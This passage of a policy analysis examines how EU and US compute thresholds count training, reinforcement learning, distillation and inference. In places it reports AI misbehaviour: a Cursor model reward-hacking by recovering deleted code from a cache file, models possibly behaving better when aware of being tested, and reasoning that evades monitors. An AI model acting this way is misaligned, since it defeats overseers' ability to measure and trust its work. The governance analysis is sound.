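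According to the European Commission, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the worked example, that threshold is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that instead leaves the parameters alone, builds an agent around the model and uses a thousand times the usual inference on each task may get much better results than one that fine-tunes the model, but its inference doesn't count towards the one-third test.

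### How accurate the estimate has to be

The Commission lets a provider choose its own method, provided that in the provider's best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 percent. The provider can use 6ND, or it can work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters, as in 6ND), L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average fraction of that speed it achieves. The Commission's example uses Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and assumes 50 percent utilisation. At that rate, the reference model's 9 × 10^24 FLOP would take about five million chip-hours, or three weeks on 10,000 chips. If utilisation were 40 percent, the same chip-hours would give 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

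With a 30 percent margin, the true total could be on either side of the threshold if the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. The worked example is well inside that range. A provider still can't subtract 30 percent from its best estimate, so it has to notify if that estimate is 1.05 × 10^25.

This is a practical problem for some developers. Epoch AI has listed 33 models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, including six between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. It believes another 22 are below the threshold but could not rule out that they reach it.

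### Inference in the Code of Practice

Inference matters more once a model is in scope. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. Under its safety and security chapter, developers run a lighter round of evaluations at "trigger points" in a model's life. These points can be defined by inference compute or by other measures, such as training compute, elapsed time and changes in user access.

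The chapter also requires evaluators to make a serious effort to bring out what a model can do, for example by adjusting test-time (inference) compute. Their efforts should at least match those of the people likely to misuse the model. If a criminal group could plausibly make a hundred attempts at a hacking task, testing a single attempt would not be enough. The requirement addresses a problem seen in the UK AI Security Institute's data, where a low token budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

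These provisions only slightly qualify Ansari's finding that the EU regime ties no obligation to inference. The Code gives inference compute as an example and sets no minimum budget, and a provider that doesn't sign the Code can show compliance by other means. Most importantly, the chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP is not presumed to have systemic risk, so its provider will probably never have to run these tests.

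### Enforcement so far

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market in August 2025, including most of those on Epoch AI's list, have until August 2027 to comply.

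The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

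Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as those about compute use.

Outsiders can't do much of this checking. When a developer doesn't disclose training details, Epoch AI often estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores. In Epoch's tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch doesn't use the method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their extra inference may change the relationship between benchmark scores and training compute. So inference scaling also makes it harder to estimate a model's training compute from its capability.

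### Models used only in-house

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) uses the case to ask whether the Act covers models that a company never releases, and warns companies not to assume such models are outside its scope.

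The duties apply to providers who place a model on the EU market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But the Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly, to include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that customers never use directly, but that a paid service depends on, would qualify. A model that only runs experiments for a laboratory's researchers probably would not. This is less clear if the model also writes the code for the company's products.

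This makes the exclusion for distillation more important. A developer could train a very capable parent model, keep it for research, and release only a smaller student trained on its outputs. The inference used to generate those outputs would count towards the student's total, but the parent's training would not. If the parent's internal use also fell outside the Act, the developer might not have to notify for either model, despite using far more than 10^25 FLOP on the two together.

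### Pressure to change the number

Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold "when necessary" to keep it in line with the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which lets it change certain details of the law without new legislation. It can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators.

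The Commission has not yet changed the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Work on the criteria for systemic risk had lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported for MLex that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July, but Article 51 still gave 10^25 in September.

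Epoch AI's list of 33 models stops around mid-2025, so the number is higher now. Only twelve developers made those models, which is consistent with the five to fifteen companies that the Code's drafters expected to face the systemic-risk duties. But the list includes models from 2023 that are no longer advanced, and the law is meant to cover the most advanced ones.

In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Lennart Heim, suggest using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly. They argue that a threshold can't track a fixed level of capability for long, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach it. The study is independent advice and doesn't represent the Commission's position.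 Companies disclose so little that the researchers say they had to rely partly on informal conversations with employees.

Meeting the study's target would require frequent updates to the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its central projection for 2030 was over 200. On that projection, even a tenfold increase in the threshold, to 10^26 FLOP, would soon cover more models than the study recommends. The projection assumes that the compute for the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, and would be too high if developers found ways to improve their models with less compute.

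Erben and colleagues list test-time (inference) compute, synthetic data and self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself, among the reasons why pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. The Commission's count includes some of the compute for synthetic data and self-play, but none of the compute for inference on users' own tasks. A higher threshold would spare the providers of many ordinary models from filing notifications, but more of the smaller models that reason at length could also fall below it. Epoch AI thinks that three of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably already under 10^25.

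## AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4: inference used to train models

In 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, trained a program called AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. The program started from random moves, learned only from games against itself, and became stronger than any human player. Nearly all the computation in its training was inference.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues built AlphaGo Zero around one neural network (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). Given a board position, the network produces a probability for every possible move and a forecast of who will win. It can play on its own by choosing the most probable move, which takes a single pass.

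During training, though, the program searched before each move. It ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, each following a possible line of play from the current position. The simulations favoured moves that the network rated highly, that had led to promising positions in earlier simulations, or that earlier simulations had rarely tried. When a simulation reached a new position, the network evaluated it once, and the program updated the average evaluation of each move leading to it. The program then picked a move according to how often the simulations had visited each one.

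The search usually found much stronger moves than the network did by itself, so the program could use its own games to teach the network. Each round had three steps, which overlapped in practice:

1. The best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, searching before every move.
2. Training adjusted the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and its forecasts towards the actual results of the games.
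3. The new network played 400 games against the old one, both using search. If it won more than 55 percent, it took over the job of generating games.

In the second step, training minimised this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of that result, π is the search's probability for each move, and p is the network's own probability for each move. The last term penalizes large parameters.

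After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. Ord (2025) calculates in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this amounts to about 1,160 rounds.

With search, the final version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. Without search, its network was rated 3,055, more than 2,000 points lower. That was only slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that had beaten the European champion in 2015 by searching on 176 processors. After repeated training, the network could therefore play almost as well in a single pass as AlphaGo Fan had with an extensive search two years before.

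We can estimate the share of inference in this training from the published figures. At 1,600 network passes a move and an assumed 200 moves a game, generating 29 million games took about 9 × 10^12 passes. DeepMind updated the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, and training on a position takes about as much compute as three passes, so learning from the games took the equivalent of about 1.9 × 10^10 passes. Generating the games therefore took nearly 500 times as much compute as learning from them. At 100 moves a game, the ratio would still be about 240.

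### Reinforcement learning on language models

Developers train language models in a similar loop. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch, a checker or another model scores them, and training updates the weights. The updated model then attempts the next batch.

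One common method compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. An attempt with reward r gets the score

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward for that problem and σ the standard deviation. (In practice, developers add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two are correct and earn 1 while the other six earn 0. Each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are correct, or all wrong, every score is zero. The developer has then paid for eight attempts and the model learns nothing from them.

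Unlike AlphaGo Zero's training, this method usually involves no separate search for a better answer, and it doesn't try to compress long reasoning into a quick reply. A model trained this way gets better at reasoning at length, but that reasoning still takes compute each time someone uses the model.

The share of inference in this loop depends on whether we measure it in FLOP or in chip time. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, so if the developer trains once on every token, generation is a quarter of the total. The accounting in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also allows for an optional pass through a reference model at another 2N, which would raise inference to 40 percent. If the developer trains on only a fraction k of what the model generates, and skips the reference model, the share is

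2 / (2 + 6k)

which is 77 percent when the developer keeps one token in ten.

Generation's share is larger when measured in chip time. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which generation took about 70, 85 and over 90 percent of each training step. In their own tests, it took 49 percent with ordinary answers and 58 percent with long reasoning. For its open model *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI assigned 20 groups of processors to generating attempts and 8 to training on them.

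Chips are less efficient when a model generates one token at a time, as it does both in reinforcement learning and when serving customers. When Epoch AI estimates training compute from chip-hours, it assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, against 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. Ignoring this difference can distort the compute estimate that a provider compares with a threshold. Suppose a provider spends equal chip time on the two stages, running at 25 percent of peak in pre-training and 12.5 percent in reinforcement learning. If it assumes 25 percent for both, its estimate of total compute will be a third too high, which is outside the European Commission's 30 percent error margin.

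### Grok 4 and later models

In 2024, Heim and Koessler could still treat fine-tuning as about one percent of pre-training compute. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 processors (*Grok 4*, 2025). Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on this stage as for Grok 3.

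Ord puts Grok 4's post-training at about 10^26 FLOP, roughly equal to its pre-training. But xAI didn't publish a FLOP count, and "pretraining scale" could mean equal chip time. With the utilisation figures in the example above, equal chip time would make reinforcement learning a third of the total FLOP rather than half. Either share is too large to leave out of a count of training compute.

It's less clear how much xAI gained. The company reported smooth improvement throughout the run, while Ord thinks Grok 4's performance didn't improve much for the compute used.

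Some developers have since gone further. In May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's product page, *Composer*, 85 percent of the compute in Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own training. This includes continued pre-training as well as reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning accounts for at most 85 percent. The figure also implies that Cursor used between five and six times the original model's compute, far more than the one-third at which the Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a provider.

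One specialised coding model doesn't establish a trend for general-purpose models, and research on how best to divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning is mixed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a scaling law to experiments with small models. Under that law, the best share for reinforcement learning grows with the total compute budget. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), that share first rises and then falls, and pre-training always gets the largest share. Neither paper establishes the best split for a company with 10^26 FLOP.

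It would help if papers disclosed how they divide the compute used for reinforcement learning. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) recommends reporting the total along with the shares used for generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model.

Carbon accounts count all this inference as training. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and emitted about 150,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, though it warns that xAI's public statements are vague. If each answer used 0.24 Wh, as Google reported for its median Gemini prompt, answering about 1.3 trillion questions would use as much electricity as training did. Large-scale reinforcement learning therefore shifts the share of emissions back towards training, even though much of the extra computation is inference.

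### Repeated amplification and distillation

Ord asks what would happen if a company applied AlphaGo Zero's whole loop to a language model. The company would start with a model that answers quickly, such as GPT-4o, and have it reason at length to improve its answers (amplification). It would then train a new model to give answers of the same quality without the long reasoning (distillation). The new model could then reason at length to produce even better answers for the next model to learn from.

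If this worked, each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run, and the model could improve a lot before the gains ran out. Ord thinks this is arguably a form of recursive self-improvement, because the model would be helping to raise its own general ability.

He is less worried about a less ambitious version, in which a company uses long reasoning only to produce better text for ordinary pre-training. This mainly lets pre-training keep growing, which existing thresholds were designed for.

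A company could also run the repeated loop privately. Ord accepts that the loop would count towards the EU threshold, but he points out that the Act's oversight begins only when a company places the model on the market, which probably leaves out a model that only helps the company's own researchers. A company could therefore make its best model much more capable without outsiders knowing, and governments might not notice the faster progress until a release. Ord suggests requiring companies to disclose their systems' current abilities and their plans for improving them.

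But he doubts that the loop will work for language models. The gains could level off after a few rounds, or each round could need a larger model, too much time or years of engineering. The loop might work only in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. As of October 2025, he knew of no laboratory that had made it work for language models, and he took that as a reason for caution.

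Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raises a more technical doubt by estimating that reinforcement learning yields something like a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write a million tokens on a hard task and then learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. The estimate is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to need a lot of compute, but it isn't conclusive, because one bit about whether a long program works may be more useful than many bits about which word comes next on a web page.

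*Olmo 3* gives some support to the worry about levelling off. Its developers fine-tuned the model on about 2.3 million examples. Much of the reasoning in them came from two other companies' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. When the developers fine-tuned it further on reasoning from another strong model, Qwen3 32B, performance fell. They concluded that imitating other models' reasoning was close to its limit.

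One method of distillation had stopped working, but Olmo's developers found another that used the same kind of data. They paired answers from Qwen3 32B with worse answers from a model about a fiftieth of its size, and trained Olmo to prefer the better ones. The smaller Olmo model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 57.6 to 62.7 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 64.6. Because Olmo was learning from other companies' models, this doesn't test whether a model can keep improving on its own output.

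Cursor has used a small version of amplification and distillation within a single model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) gives the example of the model trying to use a tool that doesn't exist. The training system inserts a hint listing the available tools, which makes the model less likely to repeat the mistake. It then trains the model without the hint to match the probabilities it gave with the hint. This distils the model's own improved behaviour, but the improvement comes from information in the hint, not from more reasoning, and Cursor applied the method to particular behaviours such as coding style and communication.

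The same training run shows why Go was an easier case. The rules of Go determine the winner exactly, so AlphaGo Zero could only earn a reward by winning. Cursor gave its model programs with a feature removed, asked it to restore the feature, and rewarded it when the tests passed. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. If a developer repeated the loop hundreds of times, a model could become very good at tricks like this. Cursor used monitoring tools to find the problem, so it is an obstacle but doesn't prove that the loop can't work.

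### Smaller models and cheaper inference

A company running such a loop would want cheap inference, since it would need so much of it. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looks for signs that companies are moving in this direction. The study came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

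It compares models with the "Chinchilla-optimal" size, named after a DeepMind model. This is the number of parameters that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, and a common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, the best use of the reference model's 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be to train about 270 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens. The reference model instead has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which makes it a little worse than the optimal model, but it needs only about a third as much compute to generate each token.

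Ruiloba Portilla finds that models shrink relative to this optimum to about 0.58 times their previous size each year, halving roughly every 15 months. The calculation uses active parameters for models that route each token through only part of the network, so some of the trend may come from that design becoming more common. The trend also can't continue indefinitely. The study cites an estimate that the smallest practical size is around 30 percent of the optimum, and another study found that models below a critical size never learn rare, complex tasks, however much data they get.

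The study also estimates how fast the cost of inference is falling. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, it tracks the cheapest model that reaches that score and multiplies the model's price per token by the number of tokens it uses. The median decline is 73-fold a year. Giving more weight to the scores with tighter estimates raises the rate to 32,000-fold, mainly because OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was so expensive. Without the score level that o1 distorts, the weighted rate is 27-fold.

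At the lowest of these rates, a set of attempts that costs $1 million today would cost about $37,000 in a year. It would cost $14,000 at the median rate and $31 at the highest, and the last figure is hardly believable. Even the median rate only describes how fast the cost of matching a fixed score falls. A company that wants to improve its best model needs attempts at problems that are hard for that model, and the cost of those attempts may not fall nearly as fast.

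Ruiloba Portilla calls this evidence circumstantial. The conditions for the loop are in place, but the data can't show whether any company is running it. Companies would want smaller models and cheaper inference anyway because they have so many customers to serve, so we would expect both trends with or without the loop.

### What a threshold catches

Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and the same amount on reinforcement learning. Counting only pre-training would put the model well under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the EU's rule counts both stages, which total 1.2 × 10^25. The rule would also have counted AlphaGo Zero's self-play. A rule like this captures much of the shift towards inference during training.

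It is less reliable for repeated distillation, because the total depends on how the developer builds each new model. Suppose the first model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and in each round the developer uses 10^24 FLOP to generate better answers. If the developer keeps training the same weights on those answers, using another 5 × 10^23 FLOP per round, all the compute adds up, and the total passes 10^25 FLOP in the third round.

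If the developer instead trains a new model each round, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP and only the latest answers, each model's total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The parent's training doesn't count, so the total stays the same however many rounds there are. Three rounds would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP altogether, compared with 1.05 × 10^25 for continuing with the same weights. A developer would therefore have little reason to choose this route just to avoid the threshold, but might well choose it to get a smaller model that is cheaper to serve.

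Adding the parent model's full training compute to every student model's total would create a different problem. A one-billion-parameter model would exceed the threshold after training on a few of Grok 4's answers, even if it learned almost nothing from them.

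## US laws set at 10^26 and frontier models trained with less

American lawmakers set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and give developers much less guidance on what to count. Some of the strongest models of 2026 were trained with fewer operations, which is a problem for the threshold. The compute these models use for inference on each task may be one reason they needed less training, but it is probably not the main one.

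### The executive order and the state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. Companies had to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These figures were interim, because the order required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. The department could therefore have lowered the threshold without a vote in Congress. It lost that power when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

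California kept the 10^26 threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that puts half its compute into reinforcement learning, as xAI may have done with Grok 4, therefore has to count that half too.

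The definition doesn't mention inference used to write synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate private training data. By the European Commission's method, the total is 1.05 × 10^26. If California's "original training run" doesn't include generating the data, the total there is 9.5 × 10^25, and the law doesn't cover the model.

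SB 53 may also have a gap when two companies train a model in turn. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the frontier-model definition. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company used more than 10^26 itself. On a literal reading, neither is a frontier developer, though a court might decide that the second company must count the first one's compute.

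SB 53 also has a revenue test. All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally. This last duty goes further than the EU's rules, which probably don't cover a model that only helps a laboratory's own researchers.

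New York's RAISE Act started with a different design. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, as published by the New York State Senate, covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models distilled from those models, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes, which the legislature passed in March 2026. The changes replaced the spending tests for developers with California's $500 million revenue test, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley.

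The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, and it drops the clause on distillation. New York thus removed a clause that addressed one of the weaknesses of the EU's count before the law applied. When a small model is trained on the outputs of a very large one, only the compute used to train the small model will count.

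The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Rule | Threshold | Revenue test | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | The Commerce Department, while the order was in force |
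| California's SB 53 | 10^26, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | $500 million for the heavier duties | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as California's | $500 million for the heavier duties | The state legislature |

Neither state's definition counts inference after training. New York's law also doesn't apply to a company that only builds on someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists companies that use, host or license other developers' models, or build applications on them, among those that aren't frontier developers. Such a company could run a thousand copies of a model on one hacking problem without having any obligations under the act.

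### Federal action

The Trump administration is promoting a comprehensive federal AI law to replace the states' separate ones, and Pozza and colleagues note that New York's act is in tension with that effort. But the administration can't cancel a state statute without an act of Congress or a successful court challenge, and both state laws still appear to stand. In December 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), described them as current sources of the 10^26 threshold.

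Both laws also let a state office accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard. California officials must consider any federal definition of a frontier model when they recommend changes to the state's definition.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a FLOP count, a capability test or an official's judgement triggers a review.

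### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasons at length before answering. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, puts R1's training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the EU's threshold and about 3.5 percent of the American one. Caparelli Piochi also notes that R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available.

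The estimate is easy to check. DeepSeek built R1 on its earlier model V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule (six FLOP per active parameter per training token), training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of the estimated total for R1.

Caparelli Piochi treats R1 as an example of "threshold decoupling", in which a model trained below a threshold matches frontier models by using more inference. R1 shows that the EU's threshold could miss a model close to the frontier. It's weaker evidence that inference made up for less training. o1 also reasoned at length before answering, so long reasoning doesn't explain why R1 would need less training than o1.

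OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute. But according to figures in 机器之心, its pre-training loss is almost the same as GPT-4o's, which suggests that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o or a very similar model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. R1 would then have needed three to fourteen times less compute than o1, not counting o1's reinforcement learning. Better training methods and data are the obvious possible explanations for that gap.

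### Claude models trained with less than 10^26

In the second case, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that many used considerably less and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figures.

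Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return. He shares the aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, but argues that loss would be a poor basis for a limit and that training compute would be worse.

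As 机器之心 reports it, Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has been so fast that it now drives most of the growth in capabilities, and that total training compute is a much worse measure of a model's ability than loss. He expects this to continue as AI speeds up research. A developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any single training run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource, because developers need a great deal of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't show up in the FLOP count of any one model.

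Kaplan has three objections to using loss. The first is that it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. To show how much that can be, he compares loss with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that Epoch AI built from many benchmarks:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
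| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within each company. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

His second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training, add other training objectives, or use test text formatted differently from what the model learned. These changes wouldn't necessarily weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Faking a weak result on a broad capability index is harder, since the developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about it. Training compute is also harder to manipulate than loss.

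The third objection applies to any limit on pre-training, including one in FLOP that leaves out later stages. Laboratories would respond by applying far more reinforcement learning to smaller base models, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, the scores of four models post-trained together improved with the size of the base model, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest on awareness of being tested, which may have made it behave better. Pachocki, by contrast, worries that a model with stronger pre-training can do more reasoning without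 writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor.

Anthropic wants to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures, including capability tests after training.

### How much the Claude figures establish

Readers on the forum LessWrong began testing the claim within hours. One of them, backslashN (2026), notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish had confirmed the figures include post-training and reinforcement learning. That rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic counted only pre-training. It is less clear whether the figures also include the inference used to write synthetic data.

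In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, in its Mythos and Fable lines, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov guesses that the models that used less are mainly earlier Opus models. If so, the US threshold still covers the strongest Claude models but not the slightly weaker ones. This is a guess, and Anthropic hasn't published a training-compute figure for each model.

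The disclosure seems credible because it isn't clearly in Anthropic's interest. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently. He also accepts that publishing the information puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

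One of McCandlish's supporting examples is harder to accept. IT之家 reports him as saying that reliance on the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident, a July 2026 break-in in which an internal OpenAI model had the broadest confirmed role, outside regulation. But he also says that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so it isn't clear how he knows that compute was the reason. Even with a lower threshold, the incident might not have been reportable in California. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The other categories require a catastrophe, theft of or tampering with a model's weights that hurts someone, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

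### Better algorithms and data

A model can perform better than its FLOP count would suggest for three reasons. Its developer may have found better algorithms or data, post-training may have improved the model more than it used to, or the model may use more inference compute per task. The first two change the parameters, W in the formula for solving a problem, and the third changes c, the compute spent on that problem.

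*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The paper puts many models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Epoch AI explains that models that push the state of the art gain about 0.6 units a year on that scale, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper combines this trend with data on training compute to work out how much of the improvement came from more compute, and attributes the rest to better software.

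If the training compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. The requirement would fall below the EU's threshold in about 15 months and below DeepSeek-R1's training compute in less than two years, even with no increase in inference compute.

The same rate explains part of the estimated gap between o1 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. At sixfold a year, seven months gives a factor of 2.8, which is about the low end of the estimate. The high end, fourteenfold, would need some further explanation, such as OpenAI using a larger base model than the task required.

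Still, the sixfold figure is an average and may not hold for every model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help large training runs much more than small ones. He gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10 percent of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements are like this, small models will catch up more slowly than the average rate implies, and regulators won't have to lower a threshold as far.

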